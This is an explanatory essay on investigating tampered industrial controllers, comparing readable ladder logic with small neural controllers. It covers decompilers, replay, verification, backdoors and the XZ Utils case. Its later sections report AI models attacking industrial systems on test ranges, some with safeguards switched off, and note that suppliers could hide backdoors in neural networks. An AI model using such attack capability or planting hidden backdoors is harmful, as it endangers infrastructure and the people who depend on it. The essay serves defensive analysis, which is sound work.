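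Researchers have recovered control logic from PLCs, usually for one model at a time. In *Denial of Engineering Operations Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Senthivel, Dhungana and colleagues (2018) built a decompiler called Laddis for an Allen-Bradley PLC. They wanted to read the logic without the manufacturer's engineering software, which can fail to display a program that the PLC is still running. Laddis converts the compiled program from recorded network traffic back into a ladder diagram. It correctly restored all 149 test programs, including 58 that other programmers had written for uses such as traffic lights and elevators. Cook describes a later tool, Similo, that works for PLCs from two manufacturers and for languages other than ladder logic.

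Investigators can also work from a copy of the PLC's memory. In a 2022 talk, *Memory Forensic Analysis of a Programmable Logic Controller in Industrial Control Systems*, Rais explains how to learn the layout of that memory from a spare PLC of a similar model. The investigator loads a very simple program, copies the memory, makes a small change to the program and copies the memory again. After enough rounds, the investigator knows where the PLC keeps each kind of information. Rais's team recovered the control logic exactly in its tests on one Allen-Bradley model. The memory also contained logic that the PLC no longer used. An investigator could find the original version of an altered program there, but could also mistake the old logic for the running program.

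A plant that has lost its source files may be able to find them with the tool described in *PLC-Bin2Src* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which matches a compiled program to a collection of source files. The tool ranked the right file first 95.89% of the time across four PLC platforms. It is meant partly for libraries that suppliers deliver only in compiled form. However, it replaces most numbers with a generic label so that programs from different platforms can be compared. It would probably match the tank program to the same file whether the limit was 90 or 900, so investigators would still have to recover the number.

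In principle, these ways of copying a program should also work for a neural controller on the same PLC, returning the 65 weights and the few lines of code that do the arithmetic.

### If someone altered the controller in service

Investigators first need to know whether the controller changed. If they have recovered the running version and have the accepted version on write-once media, they can compare the two fingerprints. A difference shows that the controller changed, and this test works equally well for rules and for neural network weights.

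With the rule-based controller, an engineer compares the program with the accepted copy and sees that the limit has changed from 90.0 to 900.0. The tank level can't exceed 100%, so this limit never stops the pump. The engineer could have worked this out without the accepted copy, since a limit of 900% makes no sense for any tank.

With the neural controller, the same comparison might show that 12 of the 65 weights have changed, one of them from 0.412 to 0.398. The engineer can't tell from this list whether the pump now stops at 91%, at 97% or never.

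Neither comparison shows whether the change was malicious. A limit of 900.0 could be a missed decimal point. An added rule that overrides a safety limit, like the ones the FBI described in 2026, would be much stronger evidence of malice. Altered weights contain no such clue, but engineers don't normally adjust weights by hand during maintenance, and a memory fault would be more likely to garble one or two weights than to change 12 slightly. If neither the supplier nor the plant has any record of retraining, the changes are hard to explain innocently.

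The type of controller also makes little difference to finding out when the change happened and who made it, because that information has to come from other records, which are often poor. Rais asked the manufacturer about logs and learned that little was available.

A plant can create better records before an incident. Yau and Chow (2015), in *PLC Forensics Based on Control Program Logic Change Detection Works*, turned the rungs of a ladder program into true-or-false checks and compared them with the values in a running Siemens PLC. When a check failed, their program recorded the time and the values. It raised an alert in both tests, one with an altered program and one with altered values in memory. It couldn't identify who was responsible, so Yau and Chow suggest also recording network traffic and searching the traffic from around the time of the alert. They accept that writing checks for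 every rung of a complicated program may be impossible, and recommend starting with the rungs that stop equipment in dangerous conditions.

At the waterworks, the check would test whether the pump is off whenever the level is 90% or higher, and it would have raised an alert at 02:10. It would work just as well for the neural controller, because it uses only the level and the pump command. But it records when the controller first failed the check, which may be months after someone altered the controller.

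To restore service, the operator can reload the accepted version of either controller. If the rule-based controller's copy is lost, an engineer can look up the limit in the tank's design documents and type 90.0 back into the program. An engineer can't reconstruct the neural controller's weights from those documents, so the operator would need another copy from the supplier or a newly trained network.

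### Replaying the night's readings

Investigators can use recorded inputs to learn much of what they can't learn by reading a neural controller. They load the recovered weights into a copy of the network on a laboratory computer, feed it the readings from that night and see what it commands at each moment. Then they do the same with the accepted weights.

If the recovered version keeps the pump running at 93% and the accepted version stops it, the altered weights caused the overflow. If both versions keep it running, the fault was already there at acceptance. If both stop it, something other than the network probably kept the pump on, and investigators should look at the rest of the PLC's program and at commands from elsewhere.

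The replay's reliability depends on the records. A PLC that runs its program ten times a second runs it 3,600 times in six minutes, while a historian that stores one reading a minute keeps about six readings from that period. That is enough for a tank that fills slowly, but not for a controller that responds to a brief spike. Some neural networks also carry information forward from earlier readings, so a replay has to start well before the incident. The records must also contain the inputs the controller received, which may differ from what the operators saw.

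A network can also give slightly different results on different computers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this when judging software that analyses networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They ran every disputed input through one fixed version of the same software and put results that missed a limit by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category. Investigators can similarly use the plant's own software version and treat a score very close to zero as inconclusive. By the time the level reached 97%, the tank network's score should have been far enough from zero for these small differences not to matter.

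Replay shows what the network did with the recorded readings. It doesn't show why, or which other readings would have the same effect. For a network as small as the tank's, the investigators can go further. They can work out the simple formula that the score follows in the region where the overflow happened. Say that it comes to

score = 11 − 0.1 × level + 0.02 × outflow

With the level at 97 and the outflow at 20, the score is 11 − 9.7 + 0.4 = 1.7, so the pump runs. The score would not fall to zero until the level reached 114%, which is impossible. This result is almost as informative as finding 900.0 in the program, although it covers only one of up to 137 regions. The investigators could also run both versions of the network on every combination of level and outflow and chart where the commands differ, which would show them everything the alteration did.

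This works much less well for a controller with 20 inputs and hundreds of units. Its formula would have 20 terms and might apply only to a tiny range of conditions, and there would be far too many combinations to try. Replay would still identify the bad commands from that night, but the operator could not be sure when the controller would give another.

### If the tampering came before acceptance

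If the fingerprints match, any tampering took place before acceptance. The controller passed its acceptance tests, which a limit of 900.0 would have failed on the first day, so the fault must appear only in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

An engineer who reads the rule-based program may find a rule that keeps the pump running past 90% in some unusual situation. The rule includes the conditions that trigger it, so the engineer can work out when else it would apply and search old records for earlier times when those conditions occurred.

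Finding such a rule takes careful reading, and people can miss it. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) reports that PLCverif, a program CERN developed to check PLC logic against stated requirements, found safety violations in one of the laboratory's protection systems that manual review had missed. But PLCverif accepts only Siemens languages, and one of its methods may be unable to handle programs with timers or counters.

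Some rule-based programs also contain parts that the plant's engineers can't read. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at a German accelerator centre. Its program had too many configurations to test every one, and it used functions whose code was read-protected. CERN's engineers checked the program against formal requirements and found discrepancies, which the developers corrected. A legibility mandate would have to address protected functions. Otherwise, a supplier could comply by providing a readable main program that relies on unreadable parts.

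For the neural controller, replay confirms that the accepted network runs the pump at 93% under the conditions of that night. That proves the network is faulty but not that anyone tampered with it. The fault may be a training error at an outflow that the simulator rarely produced. Backdoor detectors could add some evidence, but they risk false alarms. Otherwise the investigators depend on the supplier's training data, simulator and records.

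A supplier's version history is more helpful for investigating rules than weights, because it can show which employee added a particular line. One training run can change every weight, so investigators can trace a change to the run but not to a person. They then have to examine everything that went into the run. If they find nothing wrong, they still can't be sure whether the cause was an honest mistake or well-hidden tampering.

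Once the operator finds the bad rule, they can remove it, test the program and restart, preferably after someone has read the rest of the supplier's code. An engineer cannot remove a fault from a neural network in the same way, so the safest choice is to run the pump by hand or with the one-line rule until the supplier delivers a network the operator has reason to trust.

The following table brings together the answers for both kinds of tampering.

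| Question | Rule-based controller | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Did the controller change? | A fingerprint comparison finds any change in service. Reading may expose tampering from before acceptance | The same comparison works equally well in service. Before acceptance, only testing, verification or a detector can help |
| Was the change malicious? | The wording may help, but some changes look like typing errors | Changed weights with no record of retraining are suspicious. A fault from before acceptance may be an honest training mistake |
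| What did it do? | An engineer can usually read the answer, even without a known-good copy | Replay shows the bad commands on recorded readings. A full answer is practical only for very small networks |
| When was it made, and by whom? | Other records are needed. A supplier's version history may identify who wrote a line | Other records are needed. A supplier's history leads to a training run |
| What can the operator safely restore? | The accepted copy or, if that is bad, a corrected program | The accepted copy or, if that is bad, a simpler controller until a trustworthy network is available |

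The rule-based column is based on real investigations, while the neural column is based on experiments and reasoning, because the well-documented attacks on infrastructure, from Stuxnet to the water system attacks of 2026, all involved rule-based controllers. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack on a neural controller in working infrastructure, though an obscure or unrecognised case is possible.

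### Turning a network into a decision tree

Plant operators could try to combine the benefits of learning with readable logic by training a neural network and then extracting a decision tree that behaves like it. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). It records the network's action in each of a set of situations and fits a tree to these examples. It then puts the tree in control, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the examples. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

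Simple tasks need only very small trees. A tree with three nodes (one test and two outcomes) balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly. Playing the video game Pong took 769 nodes, and controlling a simulated running robot called half-cheetah took 9,757.

Later researchers have tried to keep trees small. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree directly instead of copying a network, and allow at most 16 leaves so that people can read it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove branches as long as performance holds up. Scores in the table below are comparable only within a row, and higher is better, so −149 is better than −207.

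| Work | Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Balancing a pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Vos and Verwer | Balancing a pole | At most 16 leaves | 494 | 493 |
| Vos and Verwer | Swinging up a pendulum | At most 16 leaves | −207 (with VIPER) | −149 |
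| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | At most 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Simulated walking robot | At most 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The kinds of test a program can use matter as well as its size. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) allowed each test to compare two measurements, such as the positions of a ball and a paddle. Their programs matched the neural network on half-cheetah, a simulated robot, and, with 64 nodes, on six of eight video games, but they failed to control two other simulated robots. All these results come from games and simulations. Controlling a pump is probably more like balancing a pole than making a robot walk, but someone would have to test that on the plant in question.

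There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. According to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), the field has no clear measure of interpretability, and Ringer and Tokic have not yet tested their trees on human readers. As a rough guide, at ten seconds a test, someone could read the 16-leaf tree in under three minutes and the Pong tree in about an hour. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 tests and would take more than 13 hours, not counting the time needed to work out how they fit together. That is too long for an incident, and probably too long for a useful review before acceptance.

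Even the largest tree could help explain a particular overflow, though. Investigators need only follow the path the controller took at 02:10, which might be 12 or 13 tests long if the tree is well balanced. The path gives the conditions that led to the bad command, and any other reading that meets them will produce the same command. Replaying a network doesn't reveal such conditions. A large tree may therefore be legible enough to explain an incident but not to rule out other problems.

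For this to work, the tree has to be the controller. A tree extracted from a suspect network after the overflow is a simplified copy, so it could leave out a backdoor. It could also contain errors that the network doesn't have. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree extracted from a network for a simplified version of Pong could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen, though the network didn't fail in that case. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, then proved that it would never lose. An operator who found a bad branch in a pump controller could make the same kind of repair.

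### Proving what a small network will do

The alternative is to keep the network and use verification software to check that the pump never runs when the level reading is 90% or above. If the check fails, the software can give a reading in that range at which the pump would run. If someone tampered with the network before acceptance, that example could reveal the fault before the tank overflowed.

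Verifying neural networks was slow in 2018. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could change a Pong controller's inputs at five points before its action changed. For a decision tree, the check took less than three seconds at each point. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four points and was unfinished after an hour at the fifth. Newer software uses graphics processors and handles many more types of network, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

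Their 2026 competition adopted a new format that can state properties of more than one network at once. Investigators with an accepted network and an altered one could in principle use it to search for a reading that makes the two give different commands. This would be especially useful for controllers with too many inputs to try every combination, if the software could find an answer in time.

CERN has tried verification on a neural controller meant for a PLC. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, studied a network for a cooling tower at the Large Hadron Collider. According to CERN's slides on the work, *BE ICS activities*, they compared a neural network verifier, a general theorem prover, PLCverif and ordinary testing. The network was not yet in use when CERN prepared the slides.

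The slides also distinguish the network's design from the PLC source code it is converted into and the executable built from that code. A proof about the design covers the running controller only if both conversions were faithful and nobody has altered the executable, so an operator who relies on the proof still needs to check the fingerprint of what the PLC is running.

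## Whether readable logic protects against a more capable attacker

An intruder who understands a plant will be harder to catch than one who replaces its whole program. How much legible controllers still help against a more capable attacker depends on whether the attacker can work faster and at more sites, understand the plant better, control what an engineer sees on the screen, or interfere before the plant accepts the controller.

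### Working faster and at more sites

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, is the clearest official account of attackers using AI against PLCs. The agencies warn that attackers are searching the internet for poorly protected S7 controllers and using AI to turn public information about known weaknesses into working scripts, which they disguise as monitoring tools. The scripts give attackers access to a controller's memory, settings and ladder logic. The targeted models include Siemens safety controllers. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce such scripts.

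The agencies' warning is about speed and access more than subtlety. They think the attackers are probably studying targets and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. The main text describes no case of altered ladder logic and mentions manipulated safety interlocks only in a list of possible consequences. The agencies also do not suggest that AI has made program changes harder for an engineer to recognise. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the attackers are unidentified.

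The agencies do report that the attackers read from and wrote to data blocks, where a Siemens PLC keeps values its program uses. In many programs, the tank's 90% limit would be stored there instead of in the line of code. An engineer reviewing a program therefore has to check the stored values as well as the logic.

Laboratory tests show how quickly AI models are learning to reach industrial equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of them, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the tests reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck on the range's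 ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. By May 2026, a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A harder range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-secured company network, not a plant, and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

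Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. In one, they went from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. These results show whether a model can reach and move equipment, but not whether an engineer would notice a changed program.

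Fast attacks are hardest on defenders who rely on people to read programs. Suppose a contractor looks after 40 small waterworks and attackers reach all of them in one night. If an engineer needs an hour to read each program, the review takes a working week. Software can compare all 40 running programs with their saved copies much faster, whether the programs consist of rules or weights. If three differ, the engineer only has to read those three sets of changes. Legible logic then helps the engineer decide which of the three is dangerous and which pumps to switch to manual control first.

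AI doesn't always make an attack quick or neat. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one PLC model to another. The work took hours and left the PLC unusable, which an operator would soon notice.

Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, responds to the Siemens warning in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). He thinks AI makes the problem more urgent, but the answer is still to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. That is surely right for the exposed PLCs in the warning. Disconnecting one from the internet helps more than making its program easier to read.

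### Understanding the plant better

Anyone with a copy of a plant's readable logic, including an intruder, can use it to learn how the plant works. In the 2026 campaign described in AA26-097A, the FBI found that the attackers had copied project files from PLCs to servers they controlled before changing or deleting any logic.

That order of events doesn't prove that they studied the files, because an engineer editing a program may also start by copying it from the PLC. But one altered program kept the ordinary logic and overrode only the instructions that maintained safe limits, so whoever wrote it probably understood what the instructions did. The attackers who replaced whole programs on Unitronics PLCs in 2023 needed much less knowledge of each plant.

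If the attackers had stolen the tank network instead, they would have had 65 unlabelled numbers and no comments. That might have slowed them down, though anyone with a copy of a network can run it and see what it does.

AI may make stolen information more useful to attackers. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell what explains the gap. The test covered only planning, and a plan may fail on real equipment. Still, the results suggest that attackers no longer always need a specialist to understand an unfamiliar plant.

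The usual reply is that secrecy is a weak defence. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Control logic is particularly hard to keep secret because copies exist on PLCs, engineering workstations, contractors' laptops and backup drives. An operator can change a stolen password in minutes but can't rearrange the plant after its control logic is stolen. Stuxnet's code contained the correct number of centrifuges at Natanz, even though Iran had tried to keep the plant's details secret.

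Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully apply to a pump controller, because the controller has no key that keeps it safe once an attacker can change its program. Hiding the logic may therefore delay an intruder who has little time or skill. But it also delays defenders, who may have to understand the program during an emergency, while an attacker can study a stolen copy for months. Delaying intruders doesn't seem worth delaying defenders too, unless the operator can hide the logic only from outsiders.

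NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend turning on "know-how protection", a Siemens feature that stops people without a password from reading protected parts of a program. They also recommend checking the ladder logic for changes. Both measures make sense if the plant's engineers have the password, but if only the supplier has it, the engineers may be unable to read the part they most need to check. A mandate could require every operator to be able to read its own controllers without making the programs public.

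Stealing a program from a PLC also creates network traffic that can warn defenders, possibly well before anyone changes the logic. The agencies tell operators to log the time and source of every connection that Siemens engineering software makes to a PLC, and to look for changes with no matching work order. These records are just as useful for a neural controller.

### Controlling what the reader sees

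An attacker who controls the engineering workstation may be able to show engineers a false view of the controller's program, as Stuxnet did. Readable logic doesn't protect against this and could do harm, since an engineer who has just read a clean program will be more confident that the controller is sound. An AI tool that reads the program through the same workstation would be misled by the same false view.

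Reaching that workstation mostly requires breaking into a network, which AI models can now do cheaply in tests. Falsifying the program is a separate, harder task. The Siemens warning describes scripts disguised as monitoring tools, which could mislead someone reviewing network activity, but it doesn't describe false views of control logic. There is good reason to expect more intruders on workstations, but less evidence that many of them could falsify the view of the control logic there, as Stuxnet did.

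Defenders can get around a false view of the program by reading the PLC from a clean laptop or recovering the program from recorded traffic. They can also test the controller without looking at its program. If an engineer disconnects the level sensor and feeds the PLC an artificial reading of 91%, the pump should stop. This test also works on a neural controller, but it checks only one reading under one set of conditions. An engineer with a true copy of the one-line rule can see what the pump will do at every level.

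### XZ Utils and interference before acceptance

The XZ Utils case is a good test of whether people notice tampering in software that anyone can inspect. XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. Two releases, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could have let the attacker take over servers through their remote login service.

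Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected release. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few systems in ordinary service.

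Reviewers may never have seen most of the backdoor, because most of the harmful code was not in the readable source and the released package differed from the public source they would normally have examined. A mandate that only required suppliers to provide readable source code would have the same weakness. The operator also needs evidence that the installed program was built from that source and nothing else, which it could get by having someone independent rebuild the program and compare the results.

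Open source code was much more useful once Freund was suspicious. It let an engineer who didn't specialise in security trace a slow login to its cause, and it let others confirm which releases were affected. Stuxnet's investigators also found the malware through other signs, then read its code to understand it.

Tampering with a PLC can cause a delay like the slow login. The PLC runs its program over and over, and added logic may make each cycle take longer. The secure PLC practices that Fluchs describes include tracking these cycle times. For the tank network, this would reveal extra code but not altered weights, because the controller does the same arithmetic whatever the 65 numbers are.

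Legible controllers also help against a dishonest supplier. Under certain assumptions, suppliers can hide backdoors in some neural networks that no efficient examination will find. They would have much more trouble doing so in a program short enough for an engineer to account for every line. However, a mandate for readable logic would cover only the control program. It would not change the underlying firmware, which the plant's engineers usually can't read, or the engineering software that translates the program, which also comes from a supplier.

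### How often reviewers find planted flaws

Controlled studies of ordinary software suggest that code reviewers miss many security weaknesses. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with known weaknesses. None found every weakness, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

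In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review code that contained a security flaw. Many who missed it at first found it after they were warned it was there, but 60 people, about 41%, still didn't find it.

If two people reviewed the code separately after such a warning and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the flaw about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41). In practice, both would probably miss it more often, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for another.

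*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

These results are more encouraging for investigations than for routine checks. After a tank overflows, an investigator knows that something is wrong and roughly which output to examine, but an engineer approving a supplier's routine update has neither advantage. The claim that readable programs help people notice tampering is therefore weakest for routine reviews before acceptance, where supporters of a mandate most want it to be true.

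The studies tested software developers on common programming flaws, not plant engineers on ladder logic, and comparable experiments on control programs seem scarce. Plant engineers may do better because they can check a rule against the equipment, though checking won't help with settings that have no obvious correct value. Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply by giving engineers clean and altered programs for a simulated plant, some with a warning and some without, and counting the alterations they find.

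### AI tools that read for the defender

Defenders can also use AI to read programs, which avoids the boredom that human reviewers face. AISI tried several models on its own live systems, and they found and exploited critical flaws that were previously unknown. Having the models analyse source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise. In some cases a second model filtered the reports, and AISI's engineers then checked them against the code and the running system. These were ordinary computer systems, so the result shows what AI can do with readable code in general, but not how well it understands physical equipment such as a pump.

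False alarms are a smaller problem when the plant also has a known-good copy of the program. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of harmless rungs would raise about 100 false alarms on a 5,000-rung program, which could take an engineer days to investigate. If it examined only the 50 rungs that differ from the known-good copy, it would raise about one. Legibility and integrity checks work better together than either does alone, because the comparison narrows what the tool has to examine and readable logic lets the engineer check its findings.

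AI can also help make such comparisons possible. Many plants have old, poorly documented programs, and an engineer can't check a program against a specification that was never written. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) describes using AI for the repetitive parts of moving a plant to a new control system, while engineers remain responsible for validation and technical decisions. PLC-Bin2Src, the 2026 tool that matches compiled programs to source files, could give a reader a starting point when only the compiled program survives.

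Formal verification tools give stronger assurance than an AI reader's opinion because they can prove that a stated requirement always holds. They have found faults in protection systems, including some that manual review missed.

Such a proof doesn't depend on how innocent a change looks. If a changed program can run the pump at 90%, a sound checker will not prove that it can't, however skilled the attacker. But the checker may run out of time on a complicated program, and it checks only the requirements that somebody stated. AI tools could suggest further requirements from design documents for engineers to approve.

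Engineers can also formally verify small neural networks, so this benefit is not exclusive to legible controllers. When a check fails, though, an engineer can usually correct a faulty rung of ladder logic, while a faulty network needs new weights.

### Which benefits depend on a weak attacker

A more capable attacker reduces the benefit of legibility most when a person has to notice something odd without help. The benefit shrinks much less when the person is explaining a change that has already been found or checking a program against a clear requirement.

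| What legible logic lets defenders do | Does it depend on a weak attacker? | What else defenders need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice tampering in a program nobody suspects | Largely. Reviewers miss even ordinary flaws, and a skilled attacker may leave nothing that looks odd | Time, and preferably a known-good copy to narrow the search |
| Judge from the wording whether a change was malicious | Largely. A careful change may look like normal engineering | Work orders and access records |
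| Work out what a known change does | Much less. A complicated change takes longer to understand, but its effect is still in the program | A true copy of the running program and knowledge of the plant |
| Prove that a stated safety rule holds | No, as long as the rule is correct and the checker can finish. This also works for small networks | A true copy of the running program and a sound checker |
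| Correct or rewrite a program when no clean copy survives | Only slightly. An attacker might also alter the design records | Trustworthy design documents and clean engineering software |

Readable logic helps defenders only if they can get a true copy of the running program, and that is the condition a capable attacker is most likely to undermine. A plant that can read its controllers only through one networked workstation could lose most of the benefits of readable logic in a single intrusion. Such a plant would probably gain more from a clean laptop and a tested way to copy the program from each PLC than from making its programs any more readable.
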